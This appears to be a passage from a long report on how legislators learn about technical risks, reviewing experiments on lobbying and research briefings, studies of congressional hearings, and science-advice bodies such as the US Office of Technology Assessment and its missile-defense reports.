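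*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, published in Good Authority, reports that legislators whom the firm met socially were over 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy than either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The larger figure may count only the legislators the lobbyist actually reached, while the smaller one averages over everyone the firm set out to invite. Both are much larger than the staffer's effect. Office meetings did no better than no contact at all, which is consistent with the failure of the citizen advocate's visits.

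Grose and colleagues suggest that a relaxed setting makes people more receptive and signals that the request is important. Neither reason concerns whether the policy works. If meeting in a restaurant can raise support by 12 or 25 points even when the request stays the same, a private meeting's success is poor evidence that anyone learned anything. The researchers also point out that the public can't easily observe these meetings, and that disclosure laws may not fully capture their influence.

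When a briefer has a stake in the issue, having other people in the room may help. Zelizer ran another experiment with a caucus of first-term members from both parties. Members submitted some of their own bills, and he randomly picked one from each member, which the sponsor could present at a caucus meeting and take questions on. Members asked what the bills would cost and whether existing laws already covered the problem. Because some sponsors didn't attend, the analysis covers 25 bills, nine of them selected for discussion.

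Members of the other party who attended a briefing were 28 points more likely to cosponsor the selected bills, but the standard error was 17 points, so the true effect could be far smaller. Members of the sponsor's own party who attended were 8 points more likely (standard error 6). Zelizer attributes the difference to members knowing least about the other party's bills and so having the most to learn from hearing about them.

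These discussions still lacked the rival expert that theory recommends. For example, the sponsor of a bill to let buses drive on highway shoulders described a flawless safety record in another state. Listeners could learn little from that record about the chance of a rare crash unless they knew how many miles the buses had driven. A critic with time to prepare would probably have asked about the mileage, but colleagues new to the bill might not have.

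### Researchers as briefers

Two trials tested whether contact with university researchers, who usually have less at stake in a vote than lobbyists, changes how legislators use research. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, the SCOPE trial, in which researchers emailed short fact sheets on topics related to COVID-19 to state legislators on health committees. The team randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to receive up to 75 emails over about a year, and 1,016 to receive none. Researchers sent the emails under their own names, and recipients could reply. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request to meet or to testify at a hearing.

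The team then searched legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Legislators who received the emails wrote 24 percent more posts containing such phrases (confidence interval 4 to 48 percent). But Scott and colleagues didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that used "data shows" to introduce a false claim would also have been counted.

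The emails also reduced posts about producing or spreading new knowledge to about a third of the control group's frequency. The researchers suggest that legislators who received the emails may have felt there was already enough evidence. That would be worrying in 2020, when scientists were still learning basic facts about the virus. It resembles the reaction of the state savings officials who lost enthusiasm for policy experiments after seeing a disappointing result. But the control group may instead have been asking for research because it was getting contradictory information, and word counts can't show which explanation is right.

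Personal contact played a larger part in a trial that Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues published in 2021. Their program, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, asks congressional offices what they are working on and matches them with researchers who study it. They randomly assigned 96 offices either to receive this help or not, as they explain in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The offices that received help introduced no more bills on children and families than the other offices did, but their bills used more research terms. Penn State, where the program is based, puts the increase in bills containing research language at more than 20 percent.

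Participating offices also came to value research a little more as a way of understanding problems, and they did not become more likely to pick out single studies to defend an entrenched position. The last result is the most relevant to accuracy because it is evidence against the fear that legislators only want researchers to back up their existing views. Still, legislators can misread the research their bills cite, and offices that have just received free help have a reason to speak well of research.

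Accurate data can leave an unintended impression. *Unintended consequences of disseminating behavioral health evidence to policymakers* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 133 state legislators and staff. Everyone read a policy brief on how abuse and other hardships in childhood affect later mental health, with either national figures or figures for the reader's own state. The state figures didn't make the brief seem significantly more relevant, but 61 percent of those who saw them said parents were "very much to blame", compared with 37 percent of those who saw national figures. The sample was small, and blame is a moral judgment that facts can't prove right or wrong. Still, the result is a reason to ask legislators what they took from a briefing, since they may have drawn conclusions that the briefer never stated.

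### Stories about AI

The experiment closest to technical risk concerned artificial intelligence. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the researchers worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some messages offered expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. A control message only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

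*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control message and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical problems as in economic ones. They responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so members with the least support, who may need outside information most, were harder to reach. Responses were also higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

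A story gets a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet does, but the two differ greatly in how well they help the legislator judge the size of a risk. The arrest of Robert Williams shows that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not how often that happens or whether police using other methods make more mistakes. A legislator who attends the webinar may learn the error rate there, while one who only reads the story can't work out a probability from it. The experiment measured clicks and attendance, so it doesn't show how many legislators learned the error rate and how many were left with only the example.

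### What the experiments left unmeasured

In these trials, staffers, advocates and lobbyists briefed legislators only in offices, in restaurants or by email. None of the trials randomly assigned legislators to hear the same expert at a public hearing, so they can't show whether a closed meeting informs legislators better than an open one. The restaurant trial came closest to varying the format, but it compared two private settings.

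The evidence on briefers is more useful, though modest. In-person visits from a caucus staffer changed what members supported on veterans' issues, where they had few other sources of information. The legislature had abolished its joint veterans committee a few years earlier, after which the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A one-page report would probably have less influence on a bill about AI or nuclear power, where members already hear from companies and campaigners.

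Zelizer tracked cosponsorship instead of knowledge because he found that legislators were more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know. The surveys of officials' accuracy overcame that reluctance by promising confidentiality, and a researcher could do the same after a briefing. A member who had just discussed the buses could privately estimate the chance of a serious crash in the first five years, and the researcher could later compare that estimate with the state's accident records.

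## What studies of congressional hearings show

Researchers studying what legislators learn in public hearings have relied mostly on transcripts. These record witnesses' testimony and members' questions but not what members believed afterwards, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how accurately members understood technical risk.

### How a hearing runs

The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, has the final say over which witnesses appear. Staff look for candidates, and other majority members can recommend people. Since 1970, the rules have also let minority members call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. A committee can call any number of witnesses and can subpoena someone who refuses to come.

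Witnesses usually submit a prepared statement and answer questions, and the committee publishes both. They are seldom under oath outside investigations. Each member gets five minutes for questions. A member who divided that time among four witnesses would have 75 seconds for each, including the answer. That is enough time to ask whether a reactor has ever failed a safety test, but not to follow up on an evasive answer.

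### Who gets called

For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types and tested how the mix changed in House hearings on legislation when the committee was considering a specific bill.

| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses (%) | Share when a hearing considers a bill |
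|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0 | Lower |
| State and local government | 10.6 | No clear change |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8 | No clear change |
| Membership associations | 9.4 | Higher |
| Companies | 8.9 | Lower |
| Universities and think tanks | 8.5 | Lower |
| Nonprofits | 7.5 | No clear change |
| Trade associations | 6.5 | Higher |
| Labor unions | 2.3 | Higher |

The average hearing had about ten witnesses, with fewer than one on average from a university or think tank. The data end before the recent hearings on frontier AI, but they give a baseline for judging whether those hearings had an unusually high share of company witnesses.

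Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical testimony was in House hearings from 1997 to 2016 by counting words associated with reasoning and information. They used this count as a rough guide to how many falsifiable statements a witness made about policy. Witnesses from federal agencies, universities and think tanks used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between agency officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. Falsifiable statements come close to meeting the requirements for a scorable claim, but the word count doesn't measure whether they are true.

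Committees seem to look for analysis before they write a bill, and for allies and affected groups afterwards. Ban and colleagues suggest that once a chair has backed a bill, the committee uses hearings partly to build a case for it and to learn who will support it. Hearings on bills had more witnesses and a wider mix of affiliations. The researchers measured this mix as

diversity = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the hearing's witnesses belonging to type i. Four company witnesses give a diversity of 0. Two company witnesses, a professor and an agency official give 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625. But a company, a trade association, a union and a mayor who all want the same factory built give 0.75, the highest possible score for four witnesses. Affiliations don't always reveal whether witnesses disagree.

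Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from universities and think tanks rose by 2 points. On subjects the president rarely discussed, divided government made little difference to how often committees called agency officials. When a technology is high on the president's agenda, a committee led by the other party may therefore hear less from the officials who regulate it.

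Committees also need help to find good witnesses. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had set up in 1972 to study new technologies. Two House committees had relied on it heavily. The share of their witnesses who came from universities and think tanks, which had averaged 7.3 percent, then fell by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. Because only two committees lost this support, another change affecting both could explain the drop, and party leaders cut committee staff at the same time. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that committees make up for losing their own experts by inviting more from outside. It suggests that scientists appear at public hearings partly because staff have found them in private.

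### Questions meant for voters

*When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park 2021) uses 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 to study when members send political messages instead of seeking information. Online workers compared pairs of paragraphs drawn from a sample of 3,000 and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Park used their choices to train a statistical model, which scored about a million statements on a scale from 0 to 100. On paragraphs held out of training, the model's scores correlated at 0.70 with scores based on the workers' choices. The scores are therefore rough for a single remark but more useful when averaged over many. They are also relative, so they can't show what share of hearing time members spend grandstanding.

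The same members grandstanded more when their party was in the minority, scoring 0.6 points higher under divided government and 1.3 points higher under unified government. The standard deviation of a typical member's scores over time was 4.3. Members who served on several committees scored 2.5 points higher in the most powerful ones, such as the tax and budget committees, where chairs write most of the major bills. They also scored 2.1 points higher in committees dealing with foreign affairs and national security, where the president dominates. Park argues that members turn to speeches when they have little power to make policy. The differences are modest, but they appear in the same people, which is evidence that the setting affects how members behave.

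The House Intelligence Committee holds most of its major hearings in private and had a low grandstanding score. This is weak evidence that members grandstand less behind closed doors, because the score comes from the hearings whose transcripts Park could read. Findings from one setting also may not hold in another. Park's earlier study, *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, linked posturing to polarized preferences, but in the House transcripts, committees with a wider gap between the parties grandstanded slightly less.

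A high score also doesn't mean that a question was useless. Park told workers to count praise, blame, taking a position and trying to embarrass a witness as grandstanding. In one practice example, a member praised a program and asked a witness to explain a proposal to cut it by nearly 40 percent. Workers were supposed to rate this as more grandstanding than a neutral question about keeping military medical staff trained. It does express more opinion, but it is also harder to answer with generalities. Someone questioning a company about a failed safety test would probably score high too, even if the question exposed a false claim.

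Members may grandstand most in hearings that introduce them to a new danger. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or implementation. Ban, Park and You (2026), in *Scientists in Congress*, report that both parties grandstand more when questioning researchers, particularly when the researchers come from think tanks or the issue is polarized. Republicans also question researchers less analytically, especially university scholars. When a committee is exploring a technology and has no bill yet, it may therefore ask researchers, its most analytical witnesses, some of its least analytical questions.

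Members have an electoral reason to keep grandstanding. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, tested whether voters reward it. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), describing an early version of the research, reported that members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share. Few voters watch a hearing, but members can reuse their remarks in newsletters and on social media.

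Donors may encourage members to ask analytical questions. *Buying Expertise* (Esterling 2007) studied hearings on Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. Members with a greater capacity for policy analysis asked more analytical questions and attracted more money from interest groups. Esterling argues that groups give to members who can write effective laws, so contributions reward expertise. That incentive is less reassuring if the money comes from companies whose products those members are examining.

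### Asking friendly witnesses

The minority's right to call witnesses puts opposing views in front of a committee, but members don't have to engage with them. Esterling and Park (2024), in *Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings*, returned to the Medicare hearings and counted the falsifiable, opinionated and anecdotal sentences that each member addressed to each witness. In simplified form, their model is

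expected number of sentences = exp(a + b × d²)

where d is the distance between the member's and the witness's policy preferences, a sets the number when they agree, and b shows how that number changes with distance. Suppose that a member addresses eight factual sentences to a witness who shares their preferences and that b is −0.5. The model then predicts about five sentences for a witness at a distance of 1 and only one for a witness at a distance of 2.

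Esterling and Park found that members tended to seek policy information from like-minded experts, but the result depends on how the researchers measured preferences. Medicare experts differed mainly over whether to put cost or quality first, a division unrelated to the left-right scale that describes members' votes. Conservative members were closer to the experts who stressed cost, and liberals to those who stressed quality. The pattern did not appear when Esterling and Park put everyone on a single left-right scale, as earlier studies had done. Their own method suits a technical subject better, but a finding that appears under only one measure needs testing on other subjects.

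Questioning a friendly witness can be sensible, because a witness who shares a member's goals has less reason to mislead. But when both sides do it, each side's questions may cover only half of the issue, as when a reactor's supporters spend their five minutes asking about its costs and its critics ask about accidents. Members could still learn the other half by listening to their colleagues' questioning, but a transcript doesn't show who was listening or even who was still in the room.

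### Science that one party cites

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) compared the research the two parties cite by tracing references to scientific papers in 49,345 congressional committee documents, covering reports since 1995 and hearings since 2001. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Committees that switched from Republican to Democratic control cited an average of 196 more papers in the following two-year term. These committees kept the same broad subjects, which makes the increase harder to attribute to differences between committees.

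The parties also tended to cite different papers. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, 31 percent were cited by both Democratic-controlled and Republican-controlled committees. Furnas and colleagues estimated that the figure would be 59 percent if party made no difference. As a simplified example of such a benchmark, if each party supplied half of all citations, a paper cited twice would have an even chance of being cited once by each. The gap remained when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles, so differences in hearing subjects do not fully explain it.

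The partisan divide in citations extends to technical subjects. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, combined committee documents with those of partisan think tanks. Papers in energy research drew citations from both sides about half as often as expected, and papers in computer science only 20 to 25 percent as often. The papers that both sides cited tended to be older and more prominent among scientists. Legislators assessing a new technology may therefore have little research in common, since the relevant papers are too new.

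Citing more science doesn't show that a party's legislators have more accurate beliefs. The committee documents include witnesses' statements, so many of the citations may come from people the chair invited. A committee can also cite twenty papers that all support its position. Furnas and colleagues' test of grandstanding suggests it probably doesn't explain the party gap in citations. They also note that most scientists are Democrats and may study questions that interest Democratic politicians more, which would give those politicians more relevant research to cite.

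Trust may be part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people working in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, and found that 96 percent of Democrats but 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Legislators who share these views could give the same testimony different weight. More trust doesn't always improve calibration, though, because someone who accepts whatever a scientist says will be overconfident about early results.

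### Rival witnesses and a public record

These findings weaken the case for hearings but do not refute it. Esterling and Park point out that lobbyists who work behind the scenes reach only the members who agree to see them. At a hearing, members face witnesses that someone else may have chosen. An expert invited by the minority can hear or read what a company said and contradict it. The theory of rival experts recommends this right of reply. Even if few members question that expert, their staff still receive the contradiction in writing.

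Outsiders can also correct a witness. For example, an engineer who reads testimony that a reactor has never failed a test can send the committee the date of a failure. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research showing that information aired at hearings can change the content of bills. Those changes could have reflected more accurate beliefs or only stronger pressure.

A public record deters only the false claims that someone can expose. If a witness falsely testifies that a model failed none of 200 tests, anyone with the test results can prove otherwise. The record does little to deter a vague assurance that the company takes safety seriously. The five-minute limit on each member's questions makes it easy to get away with such an answer, since the next member may change the subject before anyone can press for a number.

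The objection that chairs choose witnesses who agree with them is strongest for hearings on a bill, when the chair has usually taken a side. Some chairs invite witnesses with a range of views, and the minority's witnesses limit how one-sided a hearing can be. But by the end of the period Ban and colleagues studied, the number of witnesses appearing before Congress had fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak. Each choice of witness therefore matters more, and when only one expert dissents, members may not know whether that person speaks for a small fringe or half the field.

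We know about these faults because hearings leave transcripts. Researchers can't count how often lobbyists make unsupported claims in members' offices, or tell whether members in closed sessions ask only their allies for information. It would therefore be unfair to compare the documented faults of hearings with the promise of candor in private. The evidence suggests that hearings are better at making claims public than at testing them on the spot, so much of their value for accuracy probably depends on staff and outside experts who read the testimony afterwards.

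### Beliefs that leave no transcript

Hearing transcripts let researchers check who supplied information, whether a rival contradicted it, and whether members asked questions with factual answers. They are much weaker evidence of what members learned. A member who makes a speech for the cameras may have studied the written testimony beforehand. Another may read out an aide's careful technical question and ignore the reply. A member who changes position after a hearing may be responding to party leaders or voters rather than the witnesses.

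*Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, describes a Senate hearing held early in the coronavirus pandemic, at which four witnesses testified about the possible effects on public health and the world economy. The committee's chair, Lamar Alexander, said during the hearing that most people in the United States were "at low risk". The record does not show whether the testimony made him more or less sure of this. His statement also cannot be given a Brier score, because he did not state a numerical probability.

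## How science-advice bodies combine private work and public reports

Some legislatures have permanent offices that investigate technologies for them. Analysts in these offices gather evidence, argue and redraft in private, then publish the result so that anyone can check it. The best documented of these offices is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress from 1972 to 1995.

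### From request to report

Congress created OTA partly to help members question the executive branch's experts more effectively. In the 1972 House debate, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that agency experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned" and wanted members to be able to "ask sharper questions". Mosher therefore saw the office as a way to prepare for hearings, not replace them.

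The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes how a full study proceeded. Warner (1984) adds some details in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

1. A committee chair asked for the study, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's board and director could also propose one.
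2. Staff checked that they had the resources and that both parties were interested. The board, made up of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties, then decided whether to go ahead.
3. OTA recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, company executives and representatives of other groups with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts.
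4. Staff wrote the report, with outside contractors supplying some of the analysis.
5. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders reviewed the draft. Staff chose which criticisms to accept, but the director had to send the board a memo listing the main ones and OTA's replies.
6. Once the board had authorized release, the requesting committee received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and OTA published the whole thing.

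In the early 1980s, an OTA study took one to two years and cost about $500,000. Under the U.S. Code (2005), OTA could publish any report unless security statutes forbade it or the board chose to withhold it.

The panel let rival experts answer each other, a practice supported by the models covered earlier. OTA also did not try to get the panel's members to agree, so they had less reason to hide their doubts.

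Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) ended with options for Congress instead of a recommendation. Supporters and opponents of missile defense in Congress could use the same technical findings. But someone still had to decide which questions to study and which options to list. Richard Sclove, whose criticism the Congressional Research Service cites, argued that OTA's style hid such value judgments and made policy analysis look more objective than it can be.

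The board's own meetings, which averaged less than an hour, revealed little. Members usually approved studies by acclamation because their aides had already settled any differences with OTA staff, as theory predicts when a group can meet beforehand. The disagreements are easier to find in the printed reports.

### A missile-defense paper without a panel

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars. OTA hired Ashton Carter, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the idea of destroying Soviet missiles from space with lasers and other beams.

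Carter had full access to classified studies but kept *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) unclassified. Carter thought the paper lost nothing important as a result, because the physics was well known and the plans were still too vague for secret details to matter.

One argument in the paper shows how much a reader could learn without a security clearance. The defense would try to hit a missile while its engines were burning, when it was hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes and the American MX for three. Defense Department studies had found that a missile the size of the MX could burn out in less than one minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. By accepting that modest loss of payload, the Soviet Union could cut the defenders' time to under a minute. The engines would also stop inside the atmosphere, where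 some beams can't reach. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that neither policy nor public expectations should rest on it.

This was a background paper, so it had no advisory panel of its own and did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, $300 below the amount the director could spend without asking the board. Board members received it one day before Senator Larry Pressler released it to the press, and many readers took it for OTA's official verdict.

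The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts. All three supported Carter, and Gibbons refused to withdraw it. Warner objected that none of the three was sympathetic to missile defense, and that teams from the SDI office and Los Alamos National Laboratory had listed the paper's faults in detail.

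The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats the refusal as the test that established OTA's reputation for independence, but independence isn't the same as accuracy. The three reviews are only modest evidence that Carter was right, because Gibbons picked the reviewers and they gave their verdicts by telephone.

### The full studies of 1985 and 1988

OTA then carried out a full study for the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees. Its advisory panel included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. The panel also included executives from missile and spacecraft companies, Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, and other prominent skeptics. Warner complained that critics of SDI outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one.

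The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) set out the main arguments of each side before giving OTA's own findings. OTA judged that protecting the US population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, and noted that the Reagan administration seemed to agree. But it found that engineers could probably build a system that made Soviet attacks on missile silos much more costly. OTA said nobody yet knew how effective an affordable system could be.

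Carter's main conclusion therefore still stood after a leading opponent had been given several chances to attack it. That is better evidence for it than the telephone reviews, although Carter's paper was a starting point for the study and Carter sat on the panel.

Congress next ordered a classified study, with a public version, of whether SDI would work and survive an attack. The panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) included defense contractors, weapons scientists and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from a confidential Pentagon panel over SDI's software.

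OTA's bleakest finding was about software. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use, and nobody could realistically test a missile defense before a nuclear war. OTA saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real attack, and defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance. SDI officials disagreed, and OTA printed their reply next to the finding. They replied that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests.

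OTA also explained the SDI office's best argument for a partial defense. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

- If it fires them at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of getting through. About 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive, and about 62 of the others, for a total of 312.
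- If it protects the lightly attacked targets first, 500 interceptors save all 500. The remaining 500 can stop all three warheads at another 166 targets, for a total of 666.

With this tactic, the same interceptors save more than twice as many targets. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) added that the tactic depended on telling warheads from decoys, which nobody had shown to be possible, and that the Soviet Union might counter it with maneuvering warheads. A witness would struggle to explain all of this in a member's five minutes of questions, while a reader can work through it slowly.

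### What classification removed

OTA delivered the classified study at the end of August 1987, but the public version appeared only in May 1988. The Defense Department eventually agreed to the publication of all but the last three chapters, which covered how the Soviet Union might evade or attack the system. OTA printed only the tables of contents for those chapters and summarized their main conclusions elsewhere. It protested that the missing analysis would tell adversaries nothing new, and that withholding it "stifles rational public debate".

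Those chapters dealt with one of the main points in dispute. OTA warned in the public summary that nuclear anti-satellite weapons could severely weaken the first two phases of the system. SDI officials replied that protective measures could meet the threat. An outside engineer could read both statements but not the analysis behind OTA's, so had little basis for judging between them. Members of Congress with access to the classified study could read that analysis but could not show it to the engineer.

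Most of these findings still can't be scored for accuracy. OTA put no number on its "significant probability", and the United States never built the system. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted", while Representative Rush Holt, looking back in 2016, thought OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Helms supported SDI and Holt did not, so their opinions of OTA probably reflect their opinions of missile defense.

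### Why Congress closed the office

OTA produced about 750 documents before it closed. Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closing it, said on the House floor that OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, and Warner and others traced that view to the missile-defense reports.

The most frequent complaint about OTA, according to the Congressional Research Service, was that it was slow. Some reports came out after Congress had already decided, too late to inform the vote, though they may have been useful later. OTA's defenders answered that members didn't have to wait for the final report, because staff also gave testimony, informal briefings and interim papers. If so, OTA influenced Congress partly through private conversations that left no record, although the people giving those briefings knew that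 a reviewed public report would follow.

The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, arguing that OTA earned the trust of both parties but that too few members used it. This fits the way requests worked, since a committee chair could order a full study while a junior member could get only a background paper or a briefing. Members who never asked OTA for anything had little reason to defend its budget.

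### Efforts to rebuild it

Several bodies took over parts of OTA's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, began a trial assessment of biometric border controls in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it opened a science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies, whose committees usually try to agree on a recommendation.

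Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. According to CSRL, a group that campaigns to restore OTA, the House Appropriations Committee instead approved a 49 percent cut to GAO the following month, but that vote did not set the final budget.

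The latest attempt came in late October 2026, when four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. The bill specified no funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it.

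Two-week answers would address the complaint about slowness, but they leave no time for a panel of rival experts to meet three times or for dozens of outsiders to review a draft. An engineer on loan from an AI company might be answering questions about a future employer's products. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes quick answers and longer assessments as separate services. Legislators would need to know which they were reading. As a safeguard, every quick answer could name its author's employer and list who had checked it.

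### Britain and Germany

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) opened in 1989 and has always worked on a smaller scale. A board of MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside scientists oversees it. POST's main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages that sets out the evidence and the main disagreements without recommending a policy. The author, often a doctoral student on a short fellowship, interviews people from universities, industry, government and campaign groups. Outside experts then review the draft, and POST publishes it.

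A busy legislator is more likely to read four pages than 300, and a short note can be ready before a debate. But rival experts usually speak to the author separately, so POST depends more than OTA did on its author noticing when two interviewees contradict each other.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a research university, runs it under contract, so its analysts don't work directly for politicians. The Bundestag's research committee chooses the topics and formally accepts each report before it is published. The party groups usually seek agreement on the topics. This arrangement protects the analysts' jobs from an angry majority better than OTA's did. But seeking broad agreement may keep the office away from the most divisive questions, which OTA's board was willing to let OTA study.

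### Closed seminars for state legislators

Family Impact Seminars resemble advice bodies in some ways but keep their discussions private. They began in Washington in the 1970s. Karen Bogenschneider, a family-policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin, brought them to that state's legislature in 1993, and other states followed. Researchers present evidence on a subject such as child care or prison policy to legislators, their aides and state officials. The organizers take no position, lay out several policy options and do not invite lobbyists or the press. They also publish a written report on the research, so outsiders can check the evidence but not how legislators interpreted it.

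With this approach, the meeting can be private while the information is public, so a legislator can ask a basic question in private and a critic can still find a mistake in the published research. This is probably a more useful model for designing a briefing than a lobbyist's office visit or a televised hearing.

Evaluators have mostly used questionnaires and follow-up interviews to ask participants whether the seminar was relevant and objective, whether they had learned something, and whether they later used it in their work. Participants tended to answer favorably. But the surveys described earlier found officials who were often wrong when they felt certain, so a legislator's own report of having learned something is weak evidence. The results also may not carry over to a technology whose worst failure has never happened, because the seminars deal with social policy, where researchers can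 usually point to completed programs.

### Two failures of closed advice

BSE, or "mad cow" disease, appeared in British cattle in the mid-1980s. In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on it. They reported in 1989 that the risk to humans appeared "remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

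In 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent public alarm that they ran what the inquiry called a mistaken campaign of reassurance. It also found that officials had restricted information about the new disease in the first half of 1987, and it recommended that advisory committees make their advice and reasoning public.

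Southwood's report was public, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. Much of the later discussion among officials stayed private, and ministers kept repeating the reassuring conclusion without its warning. The word "remote" made this easier. The officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident when they used it, and members of Parliament had no number to distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a million.

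The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the British government on COVID-19, began meeting about the virus in January 2020. The government did not publish a list of SAGE's members until early May, and did not begin releasing most of the minutes until the end of that month. While ministers were deciding on a lockdown and saying they were following the science, MPs and outside scientists could not see what SAGE had concluded or how sure it was.

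The UK's Covid inquiry has criticized how closed the system was. In its first report, published in July 2024, the inquiry examined planning before the pandemic and found that advisers had too little freedom to express dissent and too little outside challenge, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. In its second, published in November 2025, it credited SAGE with producing good advice at great speed, but recommended openly recruiting SAGE's experts and routinely publishing expert groups' advice and minutes during an emergency.

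Both groups advised ministers, so legislators received the science secondhand. We also know about the two cases from inquiries set up after disasters. This is the same selection problem as inviting the forecaster who "saw it coming", because nobody holds an inquiry when a closed committee gets a risk right. The cases show some ways closed advice can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Scoring an advice office

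There is plenty of evidence about whether politicians trusted these bodies, how often they used them and what inquiries blamed them for, but little about how accurate they were, even though much of the material for measuring accuracy is public. OTA's archive, for example, is still online. A researcher could extract the claims that can be scored, hide their source and have independent specialists decide which came true. Comparing the results with forecasts that companies and agencies gave Congress in the same years would show whether OTA's panels and reviewers produced better predictions. Few of the claims come with a probability, so the researcher would mostly have to count right and wrong answers instead of calculating Brier scores.

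Testing the office alone would not show whether legislators ignore or misread its reports. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sent its summaries to every member at the same time. A new office could send its next report's summary to a random half of the members a week early, then confidentially ask both halves to estimate the probability that each of 20 statements about the technology is true.

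## Four technology disputes and what legislators were told

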